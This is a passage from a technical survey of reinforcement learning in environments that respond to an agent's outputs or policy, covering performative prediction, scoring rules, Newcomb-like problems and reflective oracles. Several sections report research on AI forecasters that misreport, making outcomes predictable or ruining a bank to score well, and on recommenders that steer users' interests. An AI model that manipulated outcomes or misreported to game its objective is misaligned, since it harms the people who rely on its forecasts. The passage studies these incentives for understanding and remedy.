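The agent also never sees what its other actions would have led to. This doesn't matter in the coin game, where the player sees how the coins land and can work out what every guess would have earned. It matters in a *multi-armed bandit*, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines as an environment with no observations, where the next reward depends only on the latest action. A gambler who pulls the left lever learns nothing about the right one, but can pull the right one next, and it will behave just as it would have if pulled first. In a reactive environment, the first action may change what the other action would lead to, so trying the other action later may not show what it would have done originally.

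*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical case from earlier work in which a model trained on patient records predicted that people with asthma were at lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the model to give them less care, it would have removed the cause of the low risk. The records contained too little data on asthmatics who received ordinary care to reveal this danger.

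Some errors, moreover, are permanent. Suppose an agent must begin by going through a left or a right door, which locks behind it. In environment A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to 0 for ever. In environment B it is the other way round. Nothing that the agent perceives before choosing distinguishes A from B. If its policy goes left with probability $x$, its expected average reward in the long run is

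$$V_A = x, \qquad V_B = 1 - x, \qquad V_A + V_B = 1$$

An agent that knew which environment it was in would get 1 in either. A learner discovers which one it is in one step too late to use the information, so if it does well in A, it does badly in B. The most it can guarantee in both is 1/2, by tossing a coin.

More experience before a fatal choice does not always help. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Each "Yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when he shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had not noticed that "Yes" kept winning might survive.

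Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask what an environment must be like for learning to work. They call a policy *self-optimizing* for a set of environments if its long-run average reward is the best possible in each. No policy is self-optimizing for the two doors. One condition that rules out the two doors is that the environment be *recoverable*, meaning that the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite run of actions. The agent need not be able to restore an earlier state. For example, a cook cannot unbreak an egg, but can still cook well if there are more eggs.

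Recovery must also be quick. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment *value-stable* if an agent that has wasted $k$ steps can catch up with one that made no mistakes, apart from small random deviations and a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. A loss of $\sqrt{k}$ is small enough, since an agent that wasted 10,000 steps would lose only 100 steps' worth of reward, but a loss of $k$ is too large. They prove that every countable set of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy.

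When the environments are deterministic, the policy works roughly as follows. The agent lists them and acts on the first one that fits its history. Occasionally it picks a listed environment in which it could get a higher reward and acts as if that one were true. If it doesn't get that reward, it rules the environment out. If it does, it alternates between the two hypotheses, requiring a closer match each time, until one of them fails. These tests never stop, so the reward lost to them must become small relative to the agent's age, and the policy relies on quick recovery for this. If the environments are recoverable, but not quickly, the theorem guarantees only that some policy repeatedly gets close to the best average reward. Its average may drop in between.

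A well-studied case is the *ergodic* MDP, in which every state remains reachable. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* had already proved that self-optimizing policies exist for all ergodic MDPs, and Ryabko and Hutter show that these MDPs are value-stable. The thermostat's room is an ergodic MDP, but the environment of a robot that can fall down a stairwell probably isn't. A better learning algorithm can't make up for that, so the robot needs either prior knowledge or someone to block off the stairwell.

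### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is also an output, and it can change the event it predicts if people read it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself less accurate. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

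Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys a predictive model with parameters $\theta$. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a data point $z$. Two different models can then claim to be the best one:

$$\theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{st}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{st}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

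The first is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. The second is *performatively stable*, meaning that it fits the data it has brought about at least as well as any other model would. Changing $\theta$ in the first formula changes both the predictions and the data, while the second formula compares predictions on fixed data.

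Stable points are what retraining looks for. In practice, organisations deploy a model, collect new data, fit a new model to them and deploy that. If this process settles down, it settles at a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so when three quantities are in the right proportion. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ says how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change, and the *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

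$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

this factor is less than 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. Without any one of the assumptions, convergence can fail. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever, and no stable point exists.

A milder case shows how far the two kinds of best model can differ. Suppose that a published probability $p$ makes the event happen with probability

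$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$$

If the forecaster starts by publishing 0, the event happens 20% of the time, so the retrained forecast is 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises the frequency to 0.28, and the next forecasts are 0.28, 0.312 and 0.3248. Each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1/3, which is the only solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.4p$ and so the only accurate forecast. The theorem also implies this convergence, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 for the squared error $(y-p)^2$, and the sensitivity of 0.4 is less than $2/2 = 1$.

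Now take a forecaster who knows about the influence and chooses $p$ to minimise the expected squared error. With probability $q$ the event happens and the error is $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise it is $p^2$:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-2p) + p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p^2$$

The minimum is at $p = 0$. The forecaster announces that the event will not happen, and it happens one time in five. The error splits into two parts, the square of the inaccuracy and the variance of the event itself:

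| Published $p$ | Actual $q$ | Inaccuracy $(q-p)^2$ | Variance $q(1-q)$ | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Publishing 0 adds 0.04 to the penalty for inaccuracy, but it also makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by 0.062. Making the event rarer may be good if it is a burglary, but the arithmetic is the same if it is a patient's recovery. The forecaster then gains by predicting that patients will not recover, because the prediction makes recovery rarer. In a reactive environment, a goal defined only by forecast accuracy therefore also rewards changing which events happen so that they are more predictable, even though the designer has never specified which events are good.

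The influence can also be strong enough to make several forecasts accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, while its readers decide on the strength of the forecast whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes $p$, a run happens with probability

$$q(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

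so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Retraining from any start below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from any start above it to 0.9. Thus an early guess, which may have been arbitrary, decides whether the bank probably survives. A forecaster who minimises squared error does something worse. The best forecast that keeps the bank fairly safe is about 0.03, with an expected error of 0.078. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, one follows with probability 0.946 and the expected error is only 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is the one that ruins the bank.

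Researchers disagree about whether to aim for the stable or the optimal solution. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. With $L = 2$, the bound in the burglary example is 0.8, which is weak for a number between 0 and 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and develop ways to find the optimum directly. Aiming for the optimum makes sense for a lender who bears the loss and is entitled to influence its own customers, but it gives a manipulated forecast to a reader who wants to know how likely the event is.

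### Paying a forecaster for the truth

Strictly proper scoring rules are the standard way to get honest forecasts of events that the forecasts can't affect. A *scoring rule* gives the forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if the forecaster's expected score is highest only when the forecast equals the forecaster's actual belief. Squared error, used as a penalty, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, whose negative is the usual training loss of large language models. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether some proper rule would still give honest forecasts the highest expected score when forecasts influence the outcome.

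For two outcomes, a little calculus shows what goes wrong. Every smooth strictly proper rule comes from a convex function $G$, and the expected payment for reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$ is

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(q-p)$$

If $q$ depends on $p$, the forecaster maximises $S(p, q(p))$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p - q(p) = q'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The left side is the inaccuracy of the highest-scoring report. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point ($q' = 0$) or $G'(p)$ happens to be zero there. For squared error, the fraction on the right is $p - \tfrac12$, so with an influence of 0.4 the report of 0 is off by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, as found above. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there is a world where exactly one report is accurate and that report does not score highest. This happens even in worlds that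 dampen the forecast's influence. For a world drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the highest-scoring report is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range.

Under this formula, the principal can reduce the error by choosing $G$ so that $G'/G''$ is small everywhere. With $G(p) = e^{kp}$, this ratio is $1/k$, so a large enough $k$ makes the error arbitrarily small. For the burglary forecast with $k = 40$, the best report is 0.35, and the event then happens with probability 0.34. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules of this kind to prove that the principal can get reports arbitrarily close to the truth when there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit.

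This rule makes the stakes very uneven. With $k = 40$, a small misreport lowers the expected score almost 800 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Nobody would pay a human expert on such terms, and an AI trained on them might learn to forecast well only when the probability is high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, the remedy fails. For small influences, the unavoidable error is then at least proportional to the influence under any rule.

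To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under a quadratic scoring rule in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, of which 948 runs finished. They measured error as the distance between lists of five probabilities. On average, the highest-scoring report was 0.10 away from the probabilities that resulted from it and 0.15 away from the accurate report. These were toy worlds in which reports influenced outcomes linearly, and the errors in real ones could be smaller or larger. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but the result applies to two outcomes and, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, to particular forms of influence.

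They prefer to keep the rule and change how the forecaster optimises. If each update adjusts the forecast while treating the current probabilities as fixed, as retraining does, the forecasts become accurate under suitable conditions. The forecaster then has no incentive to choose one accurate forecast over another, so the starting point determines whether it settles on a bank run probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

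*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) asks the forecaster for a separate forecast under each possible decision. Suppose officials impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many infections is above 1/2, and distancing always works. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to prevent the infections and a low one leads them to let the infections happen. But the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. If the forecast influences the outcome only through the officials' decision, this pair of forecasts stays accurate whatever they decide.

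Even when accurate forecasts exist, a proper scoring rule may not elicit them. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. If the forecaster reports these honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25 (the negative of the squared error). If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action, the decision maker takes the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because the decision maker doesn't take the first action. The learner has the same problem of missing data, but here the forecaster benefits from it. Boeken and colleagues also prove that, if the forecast can influence the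 choice of action in arbitrary ways, essentially no ordinary scoring rule works.

They offer two ways round this result. In the first, the forecaster receives the decision maker's own utility plus a bonus for accuracy, with the bonus too small to make a worse action worthwhile. This requires the decision maker to know a minimum gap in expected utility between the actions. In the second, the principal observes several outcomes under the same forecast and penalises only the inaccuracy, leaving out the variance. If the event has happened in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, the penalty is

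$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

whose expected value is exactly $(q-p)^2$. Applied to the burglary example, with the same forecast published in many towns, it makes 1/3 the best report. It removes the reward for making events predictable, which was the source of the trouble. But it needs at least two comparable cases, which a single bank does not provide, and it gives all three accurate bank-run forecasts the same perfect score. Honest forecasts can still do harm.

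### Experiments on hidden incentives

All these forecasters are ideal optimisers. Krueger and colleagues tested whether ordinary learning algorithms learn to act on such incentives. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner, even with unlimited capacity and training, would not act on it more often than by chance. They built two simple tests in which a learner can improve its score either by doing the task or by changing its future inputs.

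In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both vary at random around 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. The learner can therefore predict the second number less accurately to make the first number easier to predict at the next step.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should count only the current reward and always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent is acting to influence its future inputs.

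Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Large populations often failed when training also used *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own objective was as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop compares learners after early investments have raised later results, so it copies the learners that made those investments. The same would happen with the burglary forecast. Retraining takes a forecaster to 1/3, but running many forecasters in separate towns and repeatedly copying those with the lowest error would produce one that reports 0.

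Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation that a longer view doesn't explain. They ran Q-learning with no outer loop, again with a discount factor of 0, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent mostly repeats its preferred action, so its previous and current moves tend to match. Once it defects regularly, nearly every defection follows another one and earns −0.5, so the estimated value of defecting ends up no higher than that of cooperating. The opponent's moves depended on the agent's own policy, but the algorithm treated them as independent of it.

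An attempted remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investments. It reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender. The system predicted which type of article a user would click, and the article it put on top always increased that type of user's interest in similar ones. Users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training (20 learners, with copying every 10 steps) became accurate sooner, but also changed the users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single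 type of user. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues built their simulated users to drift, so the users drifted under every recommender. The evidence comes from comparing training methods, since changing only the method increased the drift while the users and the measure of success stayed the same. This comparison gives little indication of how large the effect would be with real readers, but it shows that the measure of success alone is not enough to tell whether a system will steer its inputs.

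### Agents that mistake their own influence for the world's behaviour

An agent can also shape its inputs without any incentive to do so, because it does not know that it influences them. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026) studies several agents that each receive signals from a shared environment. All their actions affect how the environment develops, but each agent models its signals as arriving with probabilities that depend on its memory and local state, and leaves out the effect of its actions on the environment.

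Such a model can still match the data perfectly. In an *empirical evidence equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one according to its model, and the model gives the signals the same long-run frequencies that they have when everybody follows these policies. The model is wrong about what would happen under a different policy, but the agent doesn't collect data on that.

Suppose a householder attributes every temperature reading to the weather, and heats whenever hot readings seem less likely than cold ones. With a weak heater, the room is hot 30% of the time if the heater is on and 20% if it is off. The householder heats, sees 30% hot readings, concludes that the climate is cold and keeps heating. This is an equilibrium, and the householder's figure of 30% is correct, though not because of the climate. With the stronger heater from before, the room is hot 90% of the time if the heater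 is on and 20% if it is off. After a season of heating, the climate seems hot, so the householder turns the heater off. After a season without heating, it seems cold, so the householder turns the heater back on. The beliefs never settle, for the same reason that retraining failed when the forecast flipped the outcome.

Hamed and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. Their agents repeatedly choose the best action under their current estimates, observe long enough to learn the resulting signal frequencies, and update the estimates. If an equilibrium exists in which each agent's chosen action is strictly better than its alternatives, and if actions have a small enough effect on the environment's behaviour, this process converges to that equilibrium. If agents instead choose actions at random, favouring better ones, a small enough effect guarantees convergence to an approximate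 equilibrium without assuming that one exists.

In a numerical example by Hamed and colleagues, two agents share an environment with four states, and a number $\alpha$ sets how much the environment's behaviour depends on their actions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the full effect). The agents' policies converged at $\alpha = 0.9$, but the second agent's policy cycled at $\alpha = 1$. An influence of 0.9 is not weak, and they report that convergence is common well beyond the range their proof covers. They leave open how such agents behave as their actions come to dominate the environment.

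## Environments that respond to what the agent would do

In almost every environment so far, the next percept depended on what the agent had done, but it can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose a power company inspects each household's thermostat program in autumn and doubles the tariff if the program would run the heater at peak hours on a freezing day. The winter is mild, with no freezing days, and two neighbouring thermostats switch on and off at exactly the same times. One household still pays twice as much as the other because its thermostat would have run the heater at peak hours on a freezing day.

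Such an environment is *policy-dependent*, meaning that its percepts depend on the agent's policy as well as on the actions taken so far. It may simulate the agent, contain somebody who predicts the agent, or contain a copy of it. To test for this, keep the whole history fixed, change the policy only in situations outside that history, and check whether the next percept becomes more or less likely. In the product formula, the policy now also appears in the environment's factor:

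$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i,\,\pi)$$

For any single policy, this is still a product of action probabilities and percept probabilities, but the percept probabilities now depend on the policy as well as the environment. In an ordinary environment, one can measure $\nu$ under one policy and use it to calculate the value of another. Here, a log collected under $\pi$ gives the percept probabilities only for $\pi$, much as deploying a model in performative prediction yields data about that model's own effects.

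### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) defines an *extended environment* as a function that takes the agent itself as an input, along with the history. The environment can therefore run the agent on histories that never happened. Rewinding an ordinary environment would not achieve this, because the agent would remember its first attempt.

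One of their examples pays the agent for ignoring rewards. The observation is always the same. After each action $a_n$, the environment takes the history so far, replaces every reward in it by 0, and computes what the agent would have done next. Write $e'_i$ for the percept $e_i$ with its reward set to 0. The new reward is

$$r_{n+1} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a_n = \pi(e'_1\,a_1\,e'_2\,a_2 \dots e'_n)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

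An agent that always takes action A earns +1 at every step, since changing the rewards doesn't change what it does. Compare a very simple learner with two actions. It starts with A, repeats its last action if that action earned a positive reward, and otherwise switches. The copy has the same record of actions but sees only zeros, so it always switches:

| Step | Latest reward | Learner's action | Copy's action | New reward |
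|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | A | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | A | B | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | B | B | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | B | A | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | A | A | +1 |

The learner averages 0, because each success leads it to act differently from an unrewarded copy. A cleverer learner might notice the pattern and start to ignore rewards on purpose. It would then be ignoring rewards because it had been rewarded for doing so, which Alexander and colleagues call a paradox.

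The *reality check* is a proposed modification to an agent. Before acting, the modified agent goes through its history and checks that it would have taken each recorded action. If so, it acts as usual. If not, the history cannot be real, and the agent freezes, repeating its first action from then on. In any ordinary environment it never freezes, so it behaves exactly like the unmodified agent.

The reality check makes a large difference in the reward-ignoring environment. With the check, the simple learner again earns +1 and then −1 for its first two actions. By step 3, the copy's history shows a second A, which an unrewarded learner would not have taken, so the copy plays A from then on. The learner has just switched to B and gets another −1. It then switches back to A, matches the copy, and earns +1 at every later step. Its average reward approaches 1, while the learner without the check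 averages 0, even though the two would act alike after every history that either could really encounter.

Alexander and colleagues tested the reality check on DQN and on PPO, another standard neural-network algorithm. The agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart. In effect, they had two identical joysticks and lost reward whenever they used a different joystick than they would have if all past rewards had been 0. Over 10,000 episodes, repeated with ten random seeds, the reality check significantly improved both algorithms. It also helped both when the environment instead rewarded them for acting as if their learning rate were half its real value.

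Another environment shows a button at a quarter of the steps. Pushing it earns +1 and leaving it alone earns −1. When there is no button, the agent's action doesn't matter, and the reward is −1 if the agent would have pushed a button and +1 if it would not. Pushing every button therefore averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per step, while never pushing one averages +0.5. In runs of 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged −0.45, DQN −0.47 and A2C (another standard algorithm) −0.50, all about as bad as always pushing. PPO did better, averaging −0.24.

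The reality check cannot help here because the environment changes only the latest observation, so the recorded actions remain consistent and the copy never freezes. Where the check does help, it makes the agent's hypothetical behaviour so simple that an ordinary learner can cope with the rewards that depend on it. Alexander and colleagues regard checking one's own history as inherently self-reflective. But the underlying learner is unchanged and has learned nothing about itself, so the experiments are better evidence that unused parts of a policy can affect rewards than that the modified agents understand themselves.

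### Scoring agents in such environments

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its expected total reward over all computable environments, with the same weights that AIXI uses:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Alexander and colleagues keep the formula but sum over computable extended environments whose total reward always lies between −1 and 1. They call the result $\Upsilon_{ext}$ and propose it as a measure of self-reflection. They argue that rewards based on an agent's hypothetical behaviour will often look random to an agent that does not consider that behaviour. This argument applies only to the average, since an agent with no self-knowledge can get a perfect score in a single environment, as the one that always takes A does.

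The new measure can distinguish agents that the old one cannot. Suppose an environment first computes what the agent would do just after taking action B. It gives a reward of 1 if the answer is A, and no reward afterwards. One agent always takes A. Another also takes A, except that it would take B again if it had just taken B. Neither ever takes B, so they behave identically, but the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.

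*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes an extreme case of this. If an environment contains the agent's code, its rewards can depend on which agent it is. For each agent $\pi$, there is then an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every step to $\pi$ and 1 at every step to every other agent. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. An environment that can only test the agent's responses, without reading its code, can have nearly the same effect. It tests responses to more situations at every step, and gives a reward of 0 until one differs from that of $\pi$, then 1 at every step afterwards.

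This case is worse than the two locked doors, where knowing the environment was enough for full reward. Here, neither knowing the environment nor imitating a more successful agent's actions helps $\pi$, because the reward does not depend on actions.

A weighted average still gives every agent a score, but the score now mixes ability with luck. An environment that singles out $\pi$ must include a description of $\pi$, so it has little weight if that description is long. An environment that rewards *only* $\pi$ is about as complex, and the two may roughly cancel. How nearly they cancel depends on the programming language that defines $K$. Alexander and colleagues concede that one could contrive a language in which the reality check raises an agent's score, and another in which the check lowers the score. They argue that natural environments mostly favour the check, but nobody knows how to define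 a natural programming language for this purpose. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on the language, but it always gives the same score to agents that behave identically.

### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

Real environments may contain people who know an agent's habits, even though most don't run its code or single it out. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. In this experiment, careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys, so the manufacturer makes every such car drive carefully all the time. Other drivers then learn that they can cut in safely, which makes journeys longer and removes some of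 the safety benefit. The experiment didn't reveal this because it measured the effect of careful actions under a random policy, and other drivers respond to the policy.

A Newcomblike decision process is like a Markov decision process, except that the rewards and the next state may also depend on the policy. It is named after Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

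In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the policy and fills the closed box with the same probability $p$ with which the player takes one box. The amounts are smaller, with 10 in the closed box if it is full and 5 in the transparent one. The expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p, \qquad \text{two boxes: } 5 + 10p, \qquad \text{policy: } p\,(10p) + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p$$

Taking two boxes earns 5 more than taking one under any given policy, but the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10.

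A *value-based* learner estimates the value of each action from experience and favours the action with the highest estimate. If it starts with $p = 0.5$, taking one box earns 5 on average and taking two earns 10, so it takes two boxes more often. By the time $p$ has fallen to 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6, and two boxes still look better by 5. As $p$ approaches 0, the learner's average reward falls from 7.5 to 5, even though its estimates remain accurate throughout.

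The policy the agent ends up with is *ratifiable*, meaning that, given that the agent follows it, every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would earn 15 by taking both. A ratifiable policy resembles a performatively stable model, and the best policy may not be ratifiable, just as the best model may not be stable.

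Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. They assume that the learner comes to choose only actions with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Common methods meet the second assumption if they keep trying every action, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. If the final policy included an inferior action, that action would have a lower estimate and the learner would stop choosing it. If a learner stops exploring, only the actions it still takes must be equally good, so in Newcomb's problem it could settle on taking one box if it stopped trying two.

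Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if it responds continuously, but a learner may never reach it. In another story from decision theory, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and waits there. Avoiding Death is worth 10, meeting him in Damascus 0 and, in one of Bell and colleagues' variants, meeting him in Aleppo 5. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability $q$ and Death follows the same odds, the expected rewards are

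$$\text{Aleppo: } 10 - 5q, \qquad \text{Damascus: } 10q$$

They are equal at $q = 2/3$, where both are about 6.7. This is the only ratifiable policy and, here, also the best one. An *ε-greedy* learner, which takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random choices, cannot settle on this policy because it nearly always favours one city. Death then waits in that city until the other looks better to the learner. A *softmax* learner varies its choices more gradually, giving actions with higher estimates higher probabilities. In simulations, it reliably reached the 2/3 policy as long as it became more decisive slowly enough.

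Softmax does not always work either. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among the actions, but any slight imbalance in the learner's policy grows. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges on this problem. In their experiments with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10, the opponent had the same move probabilities as the learner. The ε-greedy learners cycled through the moves, staying on each for longer and longer, though Bell and colleagues could not prove that this must happen.

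These results depend on what the predictor responds to. If he instead predicts the player's actual choice with 90% accuracy, taking one box earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and taking both earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The problem is then an ordinary decision process, and the same learner learns that taking one box is better. Bell and colleagues prefer their version because an AI system can randomise its choices, while someone with its source code can still work out the probabilities. They also think most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like, so ordinary learning may often be good enough.

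An alternative is to learn the value of whole policies. A learner that tried several values of $p$, each for long enough, would discover the line $5 + 5p$ and choose $p = 1$. However, there are far more policies than actions, and it is unclear how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead describes an agent that allows for a range of probabilities and plans for the lowest expected reward within that range. The implementation covers Newcomb-like problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes.

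### Worlds that contain an equal

An environment may contain a predictor as capable as the agent, and each may be trying to predict the other. AIXI cannot represent this situation because it considers only computable worlds, none of which can contain a second AIXI. It cannot give weight to a world outside that set, however much experience it gathers, so the guarantee that its predictions become accurate no longer applies.

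In game theory, an agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the policies that the other agents actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if agents with such priors play a known game repeatedly, and each acts optimally given its beliefs, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

A grain of truth is easy to arrange in small cases. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents consider only policies of one form: cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents has the same form, so each agent's policy is among the other's hypotheses. If the set of policies also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's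 last move, the best response may lie outside it.

Adding the missing policy to the first agent's hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the larger set of hypotheses changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the second agent's hypotheses. Adding that one changes the second agent's policy, and so on. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to beliefs about itself.

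Leike and colleagues obtain one with a *reflective oracle*. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. This one takes a program $T$ with access to the same oracle, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and reports whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. With $\lambda_T$ for the program's output probabilities, it must satisfy

$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1, \qquad \lambda_T(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

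The oracle can remain consistent even with a program that asks which of its own outputs is more likely and then produces the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0. But the conditions don't restrict the oracle's answer when the probability is exactly $p$, so it may answer at random. If it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither condition is violated.

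An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let a program output 1 with probability $\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$, where $V$ is the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when $\alpha$ is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is 1. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but either choice is then optimal. The optimal agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle. A world that contains this agent is also such a program, so that world is in the set of hypotheses.

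Leike and colleagues prove that this works for a very large set, which contains every computable environment as well as environments with other agents that reason about the same set. The oracle is not computable, but one version of it is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers, though without indicating how close each guess is.

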